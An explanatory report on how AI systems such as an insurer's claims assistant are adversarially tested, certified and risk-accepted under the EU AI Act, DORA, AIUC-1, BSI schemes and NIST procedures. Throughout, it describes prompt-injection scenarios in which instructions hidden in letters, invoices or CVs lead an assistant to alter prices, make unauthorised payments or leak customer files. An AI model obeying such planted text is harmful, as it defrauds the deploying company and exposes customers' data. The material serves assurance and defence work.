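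The thresholds turn part of the legal question into a statistical one. Suppose the insurer decides beforehand that planted text may change the price in no more than 1% of attempts. It also has to decide whether to compare this threshold with the observed success rate or with the upper bound, because Article 9 doesn't specify which. One success in 300 attempts gives an observed rate of 0.33%, which meets the threshold, and an upper bound of about 1.6%, which doesn't. If the insurer chooses the upper bound, 299 attempts with no successes are enough for a threshold of 1%, but a threshold of 0.5% takes 598. The assessor can report whether the system met the threshold, but the insurer has to judge whether 1% is appropriate for a tool that decides what people pay for health cover, and an authority or a court may later disagree.

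Article 9 also covers a narrower set of harms than the insurer cares about. It covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through information to users. If an applicant hides an instruction in a medical letter to get a cheaper premium, the insurer loses money, which Article 9 doesn't cover. If a clinic's letter template contains text that raises the premiums of all its patients, or makes the tool disclose one patient's diagnosis to another, fundamental rights are at stake. All three attacks could use the same technique and succeed equally often. The assessor should therefore report who bears the harm, so that the lawyers can decide which findings fall under Article 9.

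Whether the insurer should have expected such an attack is partly a factual question. Providers must evaluate risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Insurance fraud is clearly foreseeable, and it is even harder for the insurer to argue otherwise once an assessor has reported the attack.

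### Attackers under Article 15

Article 15(5) comes closest to describing what an adversarial assessor does. It requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and tampering with training data. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a planted instruction is plainly an input designed to make the model err.

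The law's wording is open to argument even when the facts are settled. An applicant who uploads a doctored letter has an account and permission to upload letters, so a lawyer might question whether the applicant is an "unauthorised third party". The applicant probably is one, since nobody authorised them to alter the price, but no number of test attempts can settle the question.

Resilience is harder to judge. No system built on a language model resists every attack, and the Act sets no maximum success rate. It requires security measures appropriate to the system's risks and context, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 15*. A tool that obeyed planted instructions in six of twenty attempts would be difficult to defend if a cheap filter would have stopped those attacks. The defence would be stronger if the attack required inside knowledge and an employee caught every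 altered price before it reached a customer. An attack count settles only part of this argument, because much of it concerns the cost of filters, the state of the art and the work of employees.

Article 15 leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Finck (2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity and hopes the analysis will inform future standards, guidelines and benchmarks. Until those exist, two careful companies could choose different tests and both claim to comply with the Act.

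Under a provision that the 2026 amendment added, the AI Act also treats a system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme creates a presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers. A company's AI system could therefore be treated as compliant, or presumed to be, without the company commissioning a new attack on it. If someone later broke in, an authority could ask whether the system had met those conditions.

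### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Article 43 determines who checks a high-risk system before launch.

| System | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant standards | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including health pricing (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | None issued | 2 December 2027 |
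| Regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the law on that product requires | Five years | 2 August 2028 |

Health pricing belongs to point 5, so the insurer would assess its own tool. The European Commission's summary of *Article 43* confirms that providers of systems under points 2 to 8 must follow internal control "without involving a notified body". For most of the uses on the list, then, no official inspector has examined the system, though someone who hears that it is high-risk may well assume that one has. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

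*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three tasks for the provider. Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring planned for after launch match that documentation. All three are reviews of documents and processes. An adversarial assessment can form part of the technical documentation, which has to include dated and signed test reports. The insurer could include the outside assessor's report there with its own tests, but nothing in the procedure obliges it to hire the assessor.

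The insurer also needs information about a model it can't inspect. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The model host's standard terms, which an insurer signed for a claims assistant, may not cover what it needs for a pricing tool.

Notified bodies do more, though they also start from the paperwork. According to the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary. It may ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned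 request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. A private assessor, such as the insurer's, can demand less because it gets only what the contract and the model host allow. But a certificate alone doesn't show that the notified body attacked the system.

For regulated products, the AI Act adds its requirements to the assessment that product law already prescribes. A manufacturer does not have to choose a third-party assessment just because its product contains a high-risk AI safety component. Notified bodies already working under those product laws may also assess AI systems if they meet certain conditions on competence and independence, and they have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

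The provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, whoever carries out the assessment. The declaration states that the system meets the requirements, and by drawing it up the provider takes responsibility for its compliance. A notified body's certificate doesn't transfer that responsibility. The provider also keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years and puts the CE mark on the system or its documents.

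### Standards, certificates and bad news

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* discusses an early example, prEN 18286, a draft on quality management that would support a presumption about Article 17. An insurer could follow it fully and still have a pricing tool that obeys planted instructions, because Article 15 covers that problem. If no suitable standard exists, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which have the same effect.

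With the presumption, a provider does not have to argue every point from scratch, but an authority can still overturn it with evidence, which could include an adversarial finding. A clean result creates no presumption, even if the assessor was excellent, because the Act attaches the presumption to published standards and specifications, not to tests.

A notified body's certificate names the provider, identifies the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. It can last up to four years for a system under Annex III and five for a regulated product, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. A test result may be out of date much sooner, as soon as the model is next updated.

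A bad test result can create legal duties even though it doesn't settle whether the system complies. A provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the companies that use it. If the insurer's assessor reports that planted text can change anyone's premium, the insurer can't put off acting until the next budget round. This gives a company that fears bad results a reason not to test thoroughly. Article 9 limits this temptation by requiring tests in any case, but the company still decides how hard its testers try to find problems.

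### Changes that require a new assessment

The provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change after launch that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. These conditions differ from the reasons for repeating a test.

If the company that hosts the model replaces it with a new version, the assessor's technical evidence is out of date. Legally, the update isn't a substantial modification if the insurer planned for such updates in its first assessment and listed the checks it would run after each one. If the insurer didn't plan for the update, its legal status depends on whether it affects compliance, and the insurer will probably have to test the tool again to find out.

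Conversely, if the insurer starts using its health-pricing tool for life insurance without changing the software, the intended purpose changes and the insurer needs a new conformity assessment. The assessor's findings about planted text remain accurate for the inputs tested, though letters about life insurance may contain content the assessor did not test.

If a notified body has certified a system, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. Under internal control, the insurer alone judges whether its change was substantial. A dated record of each version and of the attacks replayed against it would make that judgement much easier to defend.

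### A duty to attack the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act does make adversarial testing compulsory for providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them. Providers must also evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, document the adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment left them in place. Providers may use their own testers.

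The duty covers the model, and its developer must carry it out. If the insurer's hosted model is covered, as it may well be, its developer has already tested it with attacks. But the developer was looking for systemic risks such as help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, and had no access to the insurer's document reader, instructions or payment rules. The insurer can therefore learn little from the developer's compliance with Article 55 about the risk of planted text in a medical letter.

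Developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with these duties if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Union says that such codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code has a respectable argument that it complies, but a weaker legal position than one that follows a published harmonised standard.

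### An audit that the law does require

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates. The city's rules specify what the auditor must calculate.

The central figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group's candidates that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

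Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a possible sign of discrimination, but an employer with a published ratio of 0.5 has met the duty to audit. The audit result is evidence on the separate question of whether the employer has broken discrimination law. The law also doesn't require the auditor to attack the tool. A candidate might reach the top of the list by hiding an instruction in a CV, and the published ratios wouldn't show it.

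The city's rules also limit the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or allows to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can avoid the audit by giving a recruiter's opinion the same weight as the score, and an outsider can't see whether that opinion really gets equal weight. Employers whose tools do badly have a reason to avoid the audit this way, so the published ratios may look better than those of hiring tools in general.

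An audit under this law has to examine only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish a complete and honest one every year and still be discriminating by age or disability.

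## What can a customer conclude from a test letter, an attestation or a certificate?

New York City prescribes what an employer must publish about a bias audit, but no comparable rule covers most of the documents that companies send customers about the security of an AI system. Suppose a mortgage bank wants to offer the insurer's home policies to its borrowers, whose claims would go through the assistant, and asks for the assessor's report. The insurer reasonably refuses, because the report contains the exact wording of invoices that worked as attacks. It sends a two-page letter and a certificate instead.

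What the bank can conclude depends on what someone examined, against which requirements, and who answers for the result.

| Document | Object | Criteria | Who stands behind it | How long it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary letter | One version of a system | The scope agreed with the client | The testing firm | No set period | Usually the details of the attacks and the number of attempts |
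| Report of agreed procedures | The results of listed steps | None, because the reader judges the results | An accountant or similar practitioner | No set period | Whether the steps were enough |
| Assurance opinion | A specific claim, such as that a control worked | Criteria named in the report | The practitioner who signs it | The date or past period it covers | Anything outside the claim, and later changes |
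| Management-system certificate | How an organisation manages AI | A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Whether a given product resists attack |
| Product certificate | A named product or system | The scheme's requirements | The certification body or scheme owner | As the scheme decides | How the product behaves in the customer's set-up |
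| Attestation of a test | The conduct of the test | The rules for that test | An authority or the testers | No expiry, since it records a past event | The result |

### Letters, agreed procedures and opinions

A testers' letter has no standard form. It usually names the system and gives the test dates and a headline result, such as that no critical findings remain open. The bank needs to know what "critical" and "open" mean in that headline. The assessor may have rated the doctored invoice "high" instead of "critical" because it costs the insurer at most 500 euros at a time. The insurer may have closed the finding by repairing the filter or by accepting the risk. If the headline is that no attack succeeded, the bank needs the number of attempts to work out the upper bound on the success rate.

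The firm that signed the letter may not have attacked the assistant itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The outsider may repeat some of the tests or only review the methods. This is useful, but the bank should ask whether the letter describes the firm's own attacks or gives its opinion of the insurer's attacks.

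An accountant or similar practitioner can also report on agreed procedures. The insurer and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner carries them out and reports what happened, without giving an opinion. For example, the practitioner might report uploading 300 listed invoices through the customer page on 4 May and finding no payment orders in the log. Under ISRS 4400, the international standard for this work, the practitioner doesn't vouch for the choice of steps.

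Such a report suits a fixed set of attacks, because the bank's fraud specialists can see from the list that it contains no letters from fictitious solicitors. The report doesn't suit an open-ended campaign, because testers who adapt as they go can't agree on the steps in advance.

In an assurance engagement, the practitioner gives a conclusion at one of two levels. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states a positive opinion, for example that an employee approved every payment above 200 euros between January and June. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. A busy reader can easily confuse the two.

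Reasonable assurance isn't certainty either, because practitioners usually examine a sample. If a practitioner checks 60 payments at random and finds an approval for each, up to 4.9% of all payments could still lack one at 95% confidence, by the same formula that gives the upper bound after a clean test. The practitioner also needs a claim that someone can check against criteria, such as that an employee approved each payment. The claim that the assistant is secure against fraud doesn't qualify until somebody defines the attacks and a tolerable success rate.

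Software buyers know this kind of opinion best from SOC 2, a US report on a service company's general controls. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2's scope doesn't include risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection. A SOC 2 report covers either a single date or a past period. For the months since then, a vendor may offer a "bridge letter", which is only the vendor's own statement that nothing important has changed.

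Auditors can instead use criteria written for AI, such as the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The catalogue covers areas including security and robustness, data quality, and bias. The office intends cloud customers to use the audit results in their own risk analysis.

A report can have "assurance" on its cover without containing an opinion of this kind. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use the word for a constructive and possibly voluntary review of how a company built a system and how well the system works. Their method includes interviews, a rubric of good practice and a report template that borrows from accounting. They tried it on two real systems and asked six practitioners for their views, which is early evidence that people can use it. A company could learn a lot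 from such a review, but a customer should look for a signed conclusion and the level of assurance it gives before treating the report as an accountant's opinion.

### Certificates for organisations and for products

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and corrects problems. Suppose the insurer holds this certificate, and its process worked as intended when the assessor reported the doctored invoice. Someone recorded the finding, rated it and scheduled the repair for the autumn. In July the certificate would still be valid, although the attack using that invoice would still succeed.

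The bank should also read the certificate's scope statement, because the certificate may cover the insurer's data science department in one city while another team runs the assistant.

A product certificate is closer to what the bank wants to know than a management certificate, and companies often hold both. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* describes a facial recognition company with certificates for managing AI and information security, as well as a performance mark for its technology from the British Standards Institution (BSI). BSI tested the technology on controlled datasets, checked it for bias, and examined how well it handled degraded data. A police force considering it would still need to find out how well it works with the force's own cameras.

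HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, is unusually open about the limits of its AI certificate, which covers the cybersecurity of deployed AI systems. HITRUST lists these exclusions:

- the risks that arise when an organisation's own staff use AI in their work
- other kinds of AI risk, such as unfair bias, the use of personal data for training without consent, and harm to individuals
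- other aspects of trustworthy AI, such as explainability and predictability
- a complete assessment against the EU AI Act, because many of the Act's duties have nothing to do with security
- the ground that ISO/IEC 42001 covers, since HITRUST presents its certificate as a complement to that standard
- any use or obligation that the requirements don't happen to address

HITRUST wrote the list around the time it released the certificate, so some details may have changed. The omissions matter in practice. If an employee of the insurer pasted a customer's file into a public chatbot, such a certificate would not cover the leak, though the distinction would matter little to the customer.

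Even on security, a HITRUST certificate differs from an adversarial test. For the security testing requirement, the assessor examines evidence that the organisation tests its AI system and deals with the problems it finds. Someone else carries out the attacks, and the customer has to ask for those results separately.

### BSI's three schemes

BSI, which both writes standards and sells certification, launched three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. They cover different things, and only one currently leads to a certificate (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

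| Scheme | What BSI examines | Criteria | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Remote identification, some biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The procedure in Annex VII of the EU AI Act | Support in preparing for a conformity assessment, until BSI becomes a notified body |
| Performance of language-model applications | The finished application, with the company's own data, instructions and safeguards | Measures such as correctness, factual consistency, relevance and toxicity | An independent evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
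| Product-level risk management | How a company identifies and controls the risks of one AI product | A risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the standard ISO/IEC 23894 | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

BSI runs the biometric scheme as a pilot. Once BSI is a notified body, a positive assessment should lead to the certificate that the Act requires when a notified body assesses a biometric system. Until then, nothing a client receives from the pilot counts as that certificate. The high-risk rules for these systems don't apply before December 2027, so a buyer has no reason to expect a mandatory certificate yet.

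BSI's marketing makes the difference between accreditation and designation harder to see. Its service page, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, advertises "Accredited CE certification for high-risk biometric AI systems". BSI is accredited, but it must be designated before it can act as a notified body. Its German competitor DEKRA is also accredited for these systems and has not announced a designation.

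Of the three schemes, the performance assessment comes closest to answering the bank's question, because BSI tests the whole application and not only the model. But the measures in the table concern the quality of answers. An assistant that summarises genuine invoices perfectly may still follow an instruction hidden in a forged one, so the bank should ask whether BSI also tried attacks.

The bank could conclude from the risk-management certificate that the insurer has recognised invoice fraud as a risk and put controls in place. It would have to judge how well those controls hold up from the tests behind them, so the technical report is more useful to the bank than the mark. The certificate doesn't replace a conformity assessment, and BSI intends it for products that don't need a third-party assessment.

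BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. That extra trust is justified only if the validation covers the buyer's concerns. Biometric Update suggests asking what is being assessed, against which requirements, by whom, and what the certificate will be recognised for. The biometric pilot shows why buyers need to ask the last question.

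### The attestation after a bank's penetration test

The mortgage bank may have its own attestation from threat-led penetration testing. DORA, the EU's 2022 law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires the banks, insurers and other firms that authorities select to undergo this testing, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers against the firm's live systems, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the active attack phase should last at least 12 weeks.

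Article 26(7) of DORA then requires the authority to give the firm an attestation, mainly so that authorities in other countries will recognise the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) contains a template in which the authority "attests that the test was conducted in accordance with the requirements". The attestation must also list the dates, the business functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers didn't test, the other firms and IT suppliers involved, the length of the attack phase, and the documents the authority examined.

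The attestation's required contents don't include the test result. Before the test, the parties agree on targets called flags, such as access to a payment system. The testers' report and a summary for the authority state how many flags the testers reached, what weaknesses they found and any "leg-up", meaning help that the firm gave them when they got stuck. Two banks could therefore hold attestations with the same wording even if the testers reached every flag at one and none at the other.

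A separate remediation plan lists the repairs and their expected completion dates. The authority examines this plan before signing the attestation, but by then the firm may not have finished the repairs, or even started some of them. The test's end date can also mislead, because in the ECB's template it is the day the firm delivers the test summary, which may be months after the last attack.

The attestation is still strong evidence that a demanding test took place. The authority follows the test at every stage and checks the scope and the choice of testers. The attestation must also state whether the firm used its own employees as testers, and whether it relied on an exception for outside providers who didn't meet all the criteria. Few private letters contain this much information. The insurer's assessor could sign a similar statement for the assistant, listing the exact version tested,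 the access the assessor had, the hours of testing and the parts left out. The insurer could send this statement to customers without revealing any of the attacks.

A DORA attestation may have nothing to do with AI. If the insurer had one covering claims handling, the testers might have got in through an employee's email account without ever sending the assistant an invoice.

### A certificate with recurring attacks and insurance

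The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup that launched publicly in July 2025, combines testing, certification and insurance for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers had improved safety before, by testing electrical appliances and building crash-test standards for cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Kvist said. But carmakers sell the same model that was crash-tested, whereas each company connects an AI agent to its own data and tools.

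AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers adversarial testing in more depth than the other schemes here. AIUC reproduced its requirements in *Response to Consultation*, which it submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard says companies should have their agents attacked at least every three months, including with prompt injection and simulated malicious tool use. Outside experts must test just as often for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, risks that the customer has defined, and tool calls beyond the agent's authority. An unauthorised payment by the claims assistant would clearly fall under the requirement on tool calls.

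None of these testing requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. Companies are expected to record the results, assign someone to each problem and set a deadline for fixing it. The standard also calls for transaction limits, but human approval of sensitive actions is optional, so a certified assistant could pay claims without any employee looking at them. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the bank should ask what the testers found last quarter and which attack success rate they counted as acceptable.

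The number of tests can be less reassuring than it sounds. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents through AIUC-1, and AINews reports that certification required more than 5,000 simulated attacks across safety, security, reliability and data privacy. If testers split 5,000 independent attacks evenly among those four areas and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate in each area would be 0.24%. But a requirement to run 5,000 attacks doesn't show how many succeeded.

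The roles in the scheme overlap. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC first helps the company find and fix gaps in its controls, then attacks the system. An outside auditor then examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Schellman, one of these auditors, says it only assesses and doesn't advise. BSI, another auditor, limits its part to policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, so the bank can't conclude from BSI's name on a file that BSI attacked the agent.

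AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. The company seeking the certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses, which gives it a reason to be strict.

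That reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. It also applies only to losses that lead to an insurance claim, and a leaked customer file may never lead to one.

In its submission, AIUC proposed telling banks and insurers that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured, and don't reduce the institution's own accountability. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create false confidence in many places at once. If AIUC's tests missed a type of forged letter, every certified agent might have the same weakness, and a customer comparing certificates wouldn't notice.

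### Independent verification organisations

AIUC decides who may audit against its standard. Several US proposals would instead have government license private auditors, called "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Government would set the safety outcomes, and IVOs would check whether AI systems achieve them. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the nonprofit Fathom reports growing support for the idea, but it has spent two years developing the model and is not neutral.

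The proposals differ in what an IVO would certify. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes SB 813, a Californian bill that would have let companies volunteer AI models and applications for certification. A certificate would have covered a particular risk, such as children's safety. The bill stalled in 2025. Virginia ordered a study of the IVO approach in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot for AI products the following month.

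On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a federal discussion draft that would require IVOs to hold a licence from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to monitor the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. An IVO that found a serious problem would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court. Fathom emphasises that IVOs would have to examine the models with their own tools, which is more than checking a developer's paperwork. These checks would not cover products like the claims assistant.

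Legal protection is the most contentious part. The Californian approach would have protected certified companies from some legal risk in exchange for meeting a higher standard of care than is usual in the industry. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that this "doesn't mean there's no risk in the system anymore", only that there is less than the industry standard. Fathom's account of the federal draft describes enforcement against developers but no immunity for them.

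The best argument for legal protection is that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an AI system, so a company sued after an accident has to argue about it in hindsight. If meeting a known standard beforehand gave the company some legal certainty, it would have a reason to do more than its competitors. Insurers could also use the standard to set prices.

A company with legal protection has less to lose from a flaw that the independent verification organization (IVO) missed, and the person harmed may have to bear the cost. The value of the protection also depends on the quality of the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on the key risks. If IVOs compete for clients, companies will also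 be tempted to choose a lenient one. Anthropic's 2026 proposals for AI policy include safeguards against this, while OpenAI's would let developers retain their own auditor, which Fathom considers the weakest version.

A law could presume that a certified company took reasonable care, but only for the certified version and risk, and let a court hear evidence to the contrary. That would keep most of the incentive to get certified while still letting victims of an obvious failure win compensation. Complete immunity for any certified product would be much harder to justify. Fathom would make verification mandatory for catastrophic risks and keep it voluntary for harms to people and property. The proposals also disagree about whether government could block a model that fails.

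A certificate that gave its holder legal protection would have a drawback for customers that today's certificates lack. If the insurer's assistant leaked the borrowers' files, that protection might reduce what the borrowers or the bank could recover. The bank would need to secure its own right to compensation in the contract.

### What to check before relying on a document

Whichever document it has, the bank has to compare the system that was examined with the one its borrowers will use. For example, it might have the insurer's letter from March but plan to start in September.

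| Check | In the insurer's letter | In the bank's planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model as of February | The model after the host's update in May |
| Configuration | The March instructions and filter | Friendlier instructions, same filter |
| Tools | File lookup and payments up to 500 euros | The same, and sending emails |
| Threat model | A policyholder with an ordinary account | Also builders who submit estimates directly |
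| Right of reliance | The insurer is the only addressee | The bank has no agreement with the assessor |
| Date | Testing ended on 13 March | Claims start on 1 September |
| Open findings | No critical ones | Unknown below "critical" |

The letter is still useful as evidence that the insurer let outsiders attack the assistant, and perhaps that it fixed what they found. But the model has changed, and nobody has tested the email tool or the builders' estimates. The insurer could commission a targeted retest, which AIUC prefers to a full one when a company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

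The comparison works only if the document is specific. Zeltser warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate doesn't cover what the customer will use. If the insurer can't name the model version, instructions and tools that the assessor tested, the bank should assume they differ from those it will use.

A right of reliance determines whether the bank can hold the assessor responsible if the letter is wrong. An assessor normally writes for the client who pays, and the contract may exclude responsibility to anyone else. If the assessor was careless and the bank loses money, the bank may have no claim against the assessor, although national law affects how far such an exclusion holds. The bank can ask the assessor to extend reliance to it in writing, probably for a fee and with liability limited to a fixed sum. It can also have the insurer guarantee the facts in its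 contract with the bank and promise there to report any change to the model, the tools or the payment limit.

The insurer can disclose its findings without handing over the attacks. It can list each finding with its severity, whether the insurer repaired it or accepted the risk, and the date of the retest, or it can let the bank's specialist read the full report on the insurer's premises. The bank should ask about every finding, not only the critical ones, and about any exception that has an expiry date. A medium-severity flaw that the insurer plans to repair in October matters a good deal if the bank's borrowers start filing claims in September.

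## Who accepts the risk that remains after testing?

If the insurer plans to repair a medium-severity flaw in October, the claims assistant will run with that flaw until then. The mortgage bank would like to know who decided to allow this. In some companies nobody decided, and the assistant went live on its launch date while the finding stayed on a list.

### Why a measurement can't settle it

Suppose the insurer has repaired its invoice filter and the assessor's 300 new attacks all fail, so the upper bound is again about 1%. The fraud department expects perhaps 200 attempts a year with doctored documents. Even at the upper bound, about two would succeed, for a loss of at most 1,000 euros a year. If a fraudster reused one working invoice 20 times before anyone noticed, the loss would be 10,000 euros. Having an employee approve every payment would cost 100,000 euros a year, at 50,000 claims,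 three minutes each and 40 euros an hour. On these figures the insurer should leave the payments automated.

If the assessor also made 300 attempts to obtain another customer's file and all of them failed, the upper bound would again be 1%, but the calculation about payments would not help a director decide whether to accept this risk. A leak might cost the insurer little, while a customer whose file lists the jewellery in the house and the type of alarm could lose a great deal. A director could reasonably accept the payment risk and refuse the risk of a leak.

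The assessor supplied one number for each decision. The insurer supplied the wage costs, the claims volume, the expected number of frauds and its risk tolerance, which is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to bear. The board might tolerate 20,000 euros a year in fraud through the assistant, but not any known way for one customer to read another's file. A reproduced leak would then be unacceptable even if it worked only once in a hundred attempts.

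The decision also depends on what would happen without the assistant, which an assessor who tested only the assistant can't know. If human clerks pay 3% of forged invoices and the assistant pays 1%, using the assistant reduces fraud, even if the assessor's report contains many findings.

More data would not turn this decision into a measurement, because the insurer would still have to put a price on a leaked file, and it would be setting that price for somebody else. Writing the figure down is useful because others can then dispute it, but a person still has to choose it and answer for it.

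### The US government's procedure

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) sets out the US government's detailed procedure for accepting the risk of running federal information systems, with or without AI. A senior manager called the authorising official has to accept a system's risk explicitly before the agency runs it.

Suppose a federal agency uses an assistant like the insurer's to pay flood claims. The assessor reports which controls (protective measures) don't work. The system owner, who is responsible for the assistant, may repair the easy faults at once. The assessor then checks the repairs and adds the new results to the report without changing the original ones. The owner can attach a reply that explains or disputes a finding, and the authorising official reads both the finding and the reply. If the owner considers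 a finding inconsequential, it stays in the report and the agency monitors it.

The owner then writes a "plan of action and milestones" for the weaknesses that the agency intends to repair. The plan lists the tasks, the resources, the dates, and whether each repair should come before or after the system is allowed to run. A weakness that the official accepts needs no entry in the plan, but it stays on record in the assessment report.

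The official receives these documents as a package, together with the security and privacy plans and an executive summary. If an outside company operates some of the controls, the agency must make sure the company provides the information the official needs. For an assistant built on a rented model, this information may be the hardest part of the package to obtain.

Next, the official works out how large the risk is, asking the assessor or the owner about anything unclear. A senior risk manager may add information about the agency's risk tolerance and about other systems that depend on this one. The official then chooses a response, usually to reduce or accept the risk. A designated representative may do the analysis and propose the response, but according to NIST, accepting the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization".

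Finally, the official either authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation comes with conditions and normally an expiry date. For the flood assistant, the official might cap payments at 500 dollars, rule out new tools, and let the authorisation lapse on 30 June. An agency with good enough continuous monitoring may drop the expiry date, but the official must then review the risk at fixed intervals and say whether it is still acceptable. The official must also check that the owner keeps to the conditions. If the agency head has delegated these decisions, officials report them upwards so that somebody can see the combined risk of many systems.

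Private companies don't have to follow any of this, but the insurer could fit the essentials on one page.

| Entry | What the insurer might write |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The assistant obeys instructions hidden in solicitors' letters in 2 of 40 attempts |
| Evidence | The assessor's report of 13 March, with the version and instructions tested |
| Reason for accepting | Each payment is at most 500 euros, and approval by staff would cost 100,000 euros a year |
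| Conditions | The payment limit stays, the assistant gets no new tools, and the fraud team checks a weekly sample |
| Expiry | 31 October, or the day the host replaces the model |
| Risk owner | The head of claims, by name |

The conditions and the expiry date limit the decision to what the evidence supports. If the assistant gets an email tool in June, the head of claims has not accepted the risk of using it, so someone has to make a new decision.

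### Why the roles are separate

NIST lists the assessor among the people who help to assemble the package, but gives the assessor no formal role in determining the risk, choosing the response or making the decision. One good reason is that an assessor who had accepted the risk of the solicitors' letters would have to report that their own judgement had been wrong if the attack proved easier in next year's test.

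The system owner doesn't decide either. *800-137*, a set of study notes on the framework, states that an authorising official can't also own the system being authorised, because that would be a conflict of interest. The person who built the flood assistant probably wants to see it in use, and may have promised it by a certain date.

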